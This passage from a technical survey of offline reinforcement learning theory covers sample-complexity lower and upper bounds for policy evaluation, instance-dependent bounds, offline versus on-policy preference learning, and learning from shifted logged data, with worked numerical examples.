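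In this example, the process at each step is in state A, B or C. The first action moves it from A to B and from B to C, and the process never leaves C. The second action leaves it in A or B with probability $1/2$ and otherwise moves it to C. The evaluated policy always takes the first action, so the process is in C from the third step on. The behaviour policy takes the first action with probability only $1/H^2$, but at least half the data at every step come from C.

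Now suppose the class cannot distinguish A from B, so the two form one group. Most records of this group come from A, where the first action leads to B, which is also in the group. The averaged model therefore predicts that the first action usually keeps the process in the group. With $H=20$, it predicts a 10% chance of still being there at step 19, although the true chance is zero. Only about two trajectories in a million are in the group at that step, and only one in 400 of those takes the first action.

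| Horizon | Ordinary coefficient | Aggregated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14,000 | 20 million |
| 40 | 120,000 | $7\times10^{13}$ |

To turn the example into a lower bound, Jia and colleagues replace each state with many copies, so that the learner rarely sees the same copy twice. When the data consist of single transitions, the learner needs at least the aggregated coefficient divided by $\varepsilon$ records, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that groups states by their candidate values needs at most the aggregated coefficient times $H^6\log|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon^4$.

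Whole trajectories would give the learner more information, because they show where two successive actions lead. The proof removes this information by repeating each step $K$ times. In these repeats, the first of the two available actions leaves the state unchanged, and the second replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution. The behaviour policy picks each with probability 1/2. With $K=21$, all but one trajectory in a million include a fresh draw before the process moves on, so successive transitions are almost independent. The evaluated policy always takes the first action, so its value stays the same.

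This answers the objection about how the data arise, but the environment is still artificial. Even so, the result shows that no policy evaluation algorithm can have a polynomial guarantee based on realizability and ordinary coverage alone.

### Assumptions that restore polynomial rates

A polynomial number of records is enough if any one of the assumptions in the table holds in addition to realizability and concentrability. The right-hand column gives the reason each assumption fails for the families that Foster and colleagues construct.

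| Added assumption | Why the hard families violate it |
|---|---|
| Bellman completeness | Backups with the wrong family's value function differ between planted and unplanted states, so the class would need a function for every planted set. The logarithm of its size would be at least about $0.56N$. |
| A limit on $P(s'\mid s,a)/\mu(s')$ for all transitions, known as pushforward concentrability | Unplanted states lead to $Z$, but no record starts there. |
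| A small class that contains the ratio of the target policy's occupancy to the data distribution | This ratio can reveal the planted set, so the class would again have to be huge. |
| Deterministic transitions | The families need random transitions. With deterministic ones, a learner can check each record against a candidate value function directly. |

Wang and colleagues give two other sufficient conditions for policy evaluation: a data distribution close to that of the evaluated policy, or completeness for that policy. A learner can also aim for calibration, a weaker goal than an accurate value. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives calibration guarantees that do not require completeness.

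Trajectories help when $Q^\pi$ is linear in known features for every policy, not just the one being evaluated. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) proves that a polynomial number of trajectories then suffices to learn a good policy under concentrability. In the families of Foster and colleagues, trajectories help because one that begins with the second action ends in $X$ with exactly the probability the learner needs to know.

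The general proof skips states where the choice of action hardly matters. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives 0.5 now and 0.5 later. Both have value 1 and can have the same features, so no linear function of these features can describe their immediate rewards. This difference in rewards disappears if the learner skips the state and adds up the rewards until the next state where the choice matters. The learner needs trajectories to do this, because only they record what happened along the skipped path. The remaining process is a linear MDP.

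Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, reduced the number of trajectories sufficient for learning a policy from order $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ to $C^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the concentrability limit. They also showed that order $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories suffice for policy evaluation if the learner knows the behaviour policy. The improved bound for learning a policy is still large, at about $3\times10^{11}$ before constants and logarithms when $C=4$, $d=8$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The algorithm must also search over possible rules for skipping states, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this.

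The lower bounds of Foster and colleagues concern single transitions, though the overview cites them when it lists the problem as impossible for general classes even with trajectories. Any class of $k$ functions is linear in $k$ features, so the positive result covers finite classes with a number of trajectories polynomial in $k$. These results don't settle whether a number polynomial in $\log k$ is enough.

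### When the data cover only the best policy

Completeness is enough if the data cover all policies, but pessimistic algorithms are designed to work when the data cover only the best policy. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) showed that realizability of $Q^*$ and completeness are not enough under this weaker coverage.

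In the hard instance, the learner first chooses between two actions with mean rewards $\frac12$ and $\frac12+\Delta$. The better action leads through a large group of intermediate states to state B, and the other leads through another such group to state A. A safe action gives reward 1 in B and 0 in A. State A also has two other actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward $-2$, but neither appears in the data. The best possible value is therefore 1 in both states, so the learner cannot tell from the value functions which intermediate states lead to A and which lead to B. It can reliably obtain this value only in B, because in A it would have to guess which of the two unobserved actions gives reward 1.

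Telling the first two actions apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records, or about the square root of the number of states if the learner waits for repeated states. In an ordinary bandit, confusing two actions with a gap of 0.01 costs at most 0.01. Here a random first choice followed by the safe action loses $\frac12+\frac\Delta2$, or 0.505. For a target loss $\varepsilon$, the lower bound is of order

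$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

With whole trajectories, the minimum also includes $2^H$, and the bound loses a polynomial factor in $H$.

The learner can know $Q^*$ almost exactly and still not know which policy is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of choosing a policy when several value functions remain plausible. A known form of pessimism picks the plausible function with the lowest optimal value and follows its best action. Suppose one function gives two actions the values 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The method picks the second function and so takes the second action, which loses 1 if the first function is correct. The first action would lose at most 0.02, whichever function is correct.

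The algorithm instead searches for a policy that does well under all plausible functions. With completeness, its guarantee is polynomial if the best action in every state is better than all others by a fixed gap, or if the objective includes a suitable penalty such as KL. With a penalty, the number of records needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in earlier work.

Similar limits apply to learners that imitate an expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that realizability of the expert's value function is not enough for offline imitation, but that additional coverage can overcome this lower bound.

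## What a finished bound says about a particular dataset and about collecting new data

A minimax lower bound guarantees only that some instance in the class is hard. A hospital's records come from a single instance, which may be much easier, for example because outcomes vary little or one treatment is far better than the others. Bounds for individual instances measure how much such features help.

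### A bound for one instance

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, studied value iteration with a Bernstein penalty for $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps. If the data contain everything the best policy does, the loss is at most of order

$$\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{s,a}d_h^*(s,a)\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{s,a}\big(r_h+V^*_{h+1}\big)}{n\,\mu_h(s,a)}},$$

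up to logarithms and a remainder. Here $d_h^*$ is the best policy's occupancy at step $h$, $\mu_h$ is the data occupancy, and $V^*_{h+1}$ is the value of the next state under the best policy. The square root is the standard error of an average of $n\mu_h(s,a)$ outcomes. Each term multiplies it by how often the best policy relies on that average.

Suppose the best policy takes a certain action in a certain state with probability 0.5, the variance is 4 and there are 10,000 trajectories. If the data occupancy is 0.05, there are about 500 records of this decision, and its term in the sum is $0.5\sqrt{4/500}\approx0.045$. If the data occupancy is 0.5, there are about 5,000 records and the term falls to 0.014. The sum uses each decision's own coverage ratio and variance, whereas the coefficient $C^*$ keeps only the worst coverage ratio.

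Small variances can reduce the growth of the loss from $H^{3/2}$ to $H$ when the data cover all states and actions. This happens if the next state depends on neither the current state nor the action, because optimal values at the same step then differ by at most 1 and every variance is at most about 2. Steps without randomness contribute nothing, as with variance weights in linear MDPs.

The remainder is of order $H^3/(n\mu_{\min})$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive data occupancy. With $H=10$, $\mu_{\min}=0.05$ and 10,000 trajectories, the remainder is 2 before constants, far larger than the 0.045 term above. It becomes the smaller of the two only at about 20 million trajectories, so for smaller datasets the sum is more useful as a description of the difficulty than as a guarantee.

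Yin and Wang also allow for decisions that never appear in the data, in which case the bound contains a constant that does not shrink as the number of trajectories grows. If the best policy first leaves the recorded region at step 3 of 10 with probability 0.1, the constant is $0.1\times8=0.8$, because up to eight rewards, from steps 3 through 10, could be lost.

No algorithm can improve on the sum by more than a constant factor on all instances at once. To show this, Yin and Wang use two instances in which the first action determines the chance of entering a state worth $H-1$. The result is still worst-case, and a lower bound for one given instance needs a different argument.

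### Perturbing the given instance

The local proof compares the given instance with an alternative very close to it. For each state and action, let $\bar V$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the next state's value. The alternative has transition probabilities

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,a)\Big(1+x\,\frac{V^*(s')-\bar V}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which makes good next states slightly more likely. The average next value rises by $x\sigma$, and each record adds about $x^2/2$ to the KL divergence.

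In the example with 500 records, suppose the next value is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so that $\sigma=2$. A KL divergence of $1/2$ allows $x=1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$, which moves the probability of the good state from 0.5 to 0.522. The next value then rises by 0.089 on average, and the value of the best policy rises by half of that, or 0.045, which equals the term in the sum.

Yin and Wang perturb all the transitions together. The evidence from different states then adds up, so they shrink each perturbation by a factor of $\sqrt{H/\mu_{\min}}$. Their lower bound for a single instance is smaller than the upper bound by this factor, which is about 32 when $H=10$ and $\mu_{\min}=0.01$.

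A more serious problem is that the proof treats the learned policy's value as the same number on both instances, so it actually bounds the error in estimating the best policy's value. If every state has only one action, every policy is optimal and the loss is zero, but the perturbation still changes the optimal value and the stated lower bound is positive.

The argument does work for the loss when the best two actions have nearly equal values. Suppose every policy reaches the state with probability 0.5, and a second action there has a known value equal to the first action's. Raising the first action's value by $\delta$ in one instance and lowering it by $\delta$ in the other makes a different action best in each. A KL divergence of $1/2$ allows $\delta=\sigma/(2\sqrt{500})$, and Le Cam's method then gives a loss of at least 0.0056, one eighth of the term in the sum.

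In a one-step problem where every state has such a tie, the weighted form of Assouad's lemma gives a lower bound of one eighth of the sum of these losses. The hypercube therefore consists of small perturbations of an instance in which every decision is a tie. An actual hospital may have few ties, in which case most terms in the sum overstate its loss.

### When the best action leads by a fixed margin

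In the hospital with many types of patient, the majority rule treats a type if most of its treated patients recovered. If the drug's effect on each type stays fixed at $+\Delta$ or $-\Delta$, the rule's loss on any one instance falls exponentially in $n$. A fixed margin does not make the whole class this easy, because some types may be so rare that few records concern them. Let $m$ rare types each have probability $\rho$, and let doctors treat a fraction $1/C$ of them, with $C\ge2$. The remaining patients belong to one common type that needs no decision. Neighbouring datasets have a KL divergence of about $8n\rho\Delta^2/C$, which equals $1/2$ at $\rho=C/(16n\Delta^2)$. Since a wrong decision costs $\rho\Delta$, Assouad's lemma gives

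$$\frac m2\cdot\rho\Delta\cdot\frac12=\frac{mC}{64\,n\Delta}.$$

The probabilities of the rare types must add up to at most 1, which requires $\Delta\ge\frac14\sqrt{mC/n}$. At the smallest gap $\Delta$ that satisfies this, the bound equals $\frac1{16}\sqrt{mC/n}$, which is the minimax bound. The faster rates are consistent with the minimax rate because each rate applies with different features of the instance held fixed as $n$ grows.

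The table compares them for 100 types that need a decision and $C=4$. The first row gives the approximate loss of the majority rule, and the other rows give lower bounds for every algorithm.

| Features that may change with $n$ | 400,000 records | 4 million records |
|---|---|---|
| None: equally common types, $\Delta=0.1$ | $10^{-11}$ | below $10^{-80}$ |
| Frequencies of the types, $\Delta=0.1$ | 0.00016 | 0.000016 |
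| Frequencies and gap | 0.0020 | 0.00062 |

The $1/(\Delta_{\min}K)$ bounds that Nguyen-Tang and colleagues proved for linear MDPs with $K$ trajectories resemble the second row. Their lower bound means that some instance with a positive gap is hard, and the hard instance may change with $K$. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of $d^3H^3\kappa^2$. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the smallest positive data occupancy, if that occupancy is the same at every step. For $d=H=10$ and $\kappa=20$, the factor is 400 million.

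For a fixed instance, the loss can provably become exactly zero with high probability once $K$ passes a threshold. This requires a unique best action in each state that the best policy reaches. The features of these actions must also span the features of the best actions in all the states that the behaviour policy reaches. The threshold grows with the product of the values of $\kappa$ over all steps, which is $20^{10}\approx10^{13}$ for ten steps with $\kappa=20$ at each step.

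### Fixed and fresh preference data

If a bound shows that a dataset is too small, we can collect more data. Collecting more records with the same behaviour policy doesn't change the coverage, but letting the learner choose its own actions can improve it.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares offline and on-policy training for language models. A model writes two responses to a prompt and a rater picks one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater prefers a response with reward $r_1$ to one with reward $r_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{r_2-r_1})$. The learner tries to recover the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty. Both methods can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the rater's choices without a separate reward model. In offline training, all the responses come from the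 initial policy $\pi_0$. In on-policy training, the current policy writes new responses in each round.

The policies have the form $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle}$ with known features $\phi$. The target parameter $\theta^*$ has length at most $R$. Let $C(r)$ be the smallest factor such that, in every direction, the features vary at most $C(r)$ times as much under the target policy as under any policy within distance $r$ of it. The initial policy may be at distance $R$ from the target, and $C(R)$ can be exponential in $R$.

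For an error of $\varepsilon$ in $\theta$, the numbers of comparisons are of order

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ offline},\qquad \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C(R)\log\frac R\varepsilon\Big\}\ \text{ on-policy},$$

leaving aside the dimension and some logarithms. The first is a lower bound for every learner restricted to samples from $\pi_0$, and the second is a guarantee for DPO. Kim and colleagues emphasise the term $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$, but for small $\varepsilon$ the other term dominates. On-policy training therefore does not remove the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$. It removes the coverage coefficient from that factor.

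The guarantee assumes that the target belongs to the policy class and that its features vary in every direction. It also assumes that coverage does not change too irregularly with distance and that rewards stay within a fixed range however large $R$ is. The rater must follow the true preferences in every round, or the policy converges to the rater's errors.

On-policy training collects better data as the policy improves. If the current policy is at distance $r$ from the target, the next one is at distance about $R\sqrt{C(r)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per round. The table uses $R=10$, $C(r)=e^r$ and $n=100{,}000$, with the constants set to 1.

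| Round | Distance before | $C(r)$ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,000 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 109 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 1.04 | 0.032 |

After 400,000 comparisons the error is 0.032. With the constants again set to 1, the offline lower bound for the same error is about 21 million comparisons. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks further, the ratio of the second count to the first approaches $C(R)/R^2$ up to logarithmic factors, and $C(R)/R^2$ is about 220 here.

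In the hard instances for the lower bound, $\pi_0$ almost always produces the same response. It produces each of $d$ other responses with probability only $q=e^{1-R}$, but the target policy produces all of them about equally often. Hidden signs shift the parameters of these $d$ responses up or down by $\tau$.

Kim and colleagues credit the Yang–Barron method, a version of Fano's method that bounds the information in the data by covering the family with a few reference distributions. Their proof instead uses Fano's inequality on a packing of sign vectors and bounds the KL divergence between each pair.

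Assouad's lemma also gives the rate. One comparison adds at most $q\tau^2$ to the KL divergence between neighbours, so $n$ comparisons allow $\tau=1/\sqrt{2nq}$. The absolute errors in one coordinate on two neighbours add up to at least $2\tau$, and the total error over all coordinates is therefore at least

$$\frac d2\cdot2\tau\cdot\frac12=\frac d{\sqrt{8nq}}$$

on some instance, provided $n$ is large enough that $\tau\le1/d$. Since $1/q$ is of the same order as $C(R)$, this is the published rate of $d\sqrt{C(R)/n}$.

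These bounds measure error in the policy's parameters. When the policy is near the target, its KL divergence from the target is proportional to the square of that error, so the offline requirement of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ samples is consistent with the $1/n$ rates for penalised objectives.

The lower bound applies only to responses from $\pi_0$, and a better choice of responses can avoid it. Kim and colleagues give a two-round method that draws half of the pairs from a distribution designed to cover all the features. About $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons then suffice, regardless of the coverage of $\pi_0$, when error is weighted by how much the features vary under the target policy. Developers can collect the designed half before training starts, but they must first compute a suitable distribution of responses for every prompt.

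### Counting information when the learner chooses actions

The earlier formula for data from an adaptive rule also covers a learner that chooses its own actions. For $n$ logged records and additional new ones, it becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{s,a}\Big(n\mu(s,a)+\mathbb E_P\big[N_{\text{new}}(s,a)\big]\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{s,a}\,\|\,Q_{s,a}).$$

With logged data alone, the behaviour policy fixes the counts. When the learner also collects new data, the proof must bound the new counts for every possible algorithm, including one that always tries the uncertain action.

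In the hospital with $S$ equally common types, suppose the learner can treat $T$ new patients. On average at most $T/S$ of them belong to any one type, even if all of them receive the drug. The KL divergence between neighbours is then at most about $8\Delta^2(n/C+T)/S$, and the hypercube bound becomes

$$\frac1{16}\sqrt{\frac{S}{n/C+T}}.$$

A log of 40,000 records is equivalent to 10,000 new patients when $C=4$ and to 1,000 when $C=40$. If each type has $M$ equally plausible treatments instead of one uncertain drug, the learner has to divide its trials among them, so $T/M$ replaces $T$.

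Whether it helps to mix the two sources depends on how much of the learner's budget a logged record uses. If it uses as much as a new trial, the learner has a fixed total to divide between $n$ and $T$. The sum $n/C+T/M$ is linear in this division, so the best choice is to put the whole total into one source. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) reports a 2021 proof by Xie and colleagues that, for MDPs, no mixture improves on the better single source in the worst case.

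Wagenmaker and Pacchiano instead ask how many new episodes a learner needs in a linear MDP, given the logged data. They combine the feature matrix of the logged data with the one that the best exploration would add. The remaining uncertainty about each policy must be small relative to that policy's gap from the best one, or to $\varepsilon$ if that is larger, so the learner needs little data about clearly bad policies. The smallest number of new episodes that meets this requirement is sufficient and necessary, up to powers of the horizon and lower-order terms. They also give an example where using logged and new data together does better than using either alone.

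New data can also confirm that a policy is good. Suppose doctors gave the drug to everybody. If the drug is best, copying them is optimal and $C^*=1$, but no record shows how patients would have done without it, so the learner cannot verify that the policy is best. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that coverage sufficient to find a good policy is not, in general, sufficient to verify one. Verification also requires enough data on the alternatives to rule out that any of them is much better.

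### Logs from a changed environment

Old hospital records may describe patients or procedures that have since changed. Suppose the drug's effect in the logs can differ from its current effect by up to $b$. If the current effect is $+\Delta$ or $-\Delta$, the effect in the logs may be only $+(\Delta-b)$ or $-(\Delta-b)$, or zero if $b\ge\Delta$. The KL divergence between neighbours is then about

$$\frac{8}{S}\Big(\frac nC\,\max\{\Delta-b,0\}^2+T\Delta^2\Big).$$

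The table sets this to $1/2$ for $S=100$, $C=4$, a million logged records and 10,000 new patients.

| Largest change $b$ | Gap $\Delta$ | Lower bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0049 | 0.0012 |
| 0.005 | 0.0096 | 0.0024 |
| 0.01 | 0.0141 | 0.0035 |
| 0.02 | 0.0223 | 0.0056 |
| 0.025 or more | 0.025 | 0.0063 |

The hidden gap is roughly the possible change plus the statistical error of the combined data, capped at the gap for new data alone. If the possible change is 2.5 percentage points, a million old records do not reduce the gap in this bound.

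Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in MDPs. Let $\nu$ bound the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new transition probabilities from any state and action. With $N$ logged trajectories and $K$ new ones, their algorithm has a loss of order

$$H\min\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{SA}K},\ H\nu+\sqrt{\frac S{N/C+K/A}}\Big\}$$

up to logarithms, where $C$ compares the best policy's occupancy in the new environment with the logged occupancy in the old one. The lower bound has the same form, with the smaller of $A$ and $C$ rounded down in place of $A$.

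For $H=10$, $S=100$, $A=C=4$, a million logged trajectories and 10,000 new ones, the expression is 0.2 if there is no shift and 2 if only the new data are used, ignoring constants. The logs stop helping once $\nu$ reaches about 0.018. If a transition has two possible next states, this means the probability of each changes by 0.9 percentage points. The limit is so strict because a small error can occur at each of the $H$ steps in the horizon and affect up to $H$ later rewards.

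For a fixed margin $\Delta_{\min}$, the upper and lower bounds give different limits on the tolerable shift $\nu$. The upper bound guarantees that logged data reduce the number of new episodes only if $H^2\nu<\Delta_{\min}$, while the lower bound does not rule out savings up to $\nu=\Delta_{\min}$. At $H=10$ and $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$, these limits on $\nu$ are 0.001 and 0.1.

The algorithm must be given a bound on the shift. Without one, a proof can use two instances that have the same old environment and differ only in the new one. The logs then add nothing to the KL divergence, and a learner that saves trials by relying on them will fail when they are misleading. Wu and colleagues cite a result for bandits that, without such knowledge, no method can guarantee an improvement over using new data alone. They also give a method that tries several guesses for the shift while it learns. If the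 shift is large, its guarantee for the total loss during learning is worse than that of ignoring the logs by a factor of about $H\sqrt{SA}$, which is 200 in this example.
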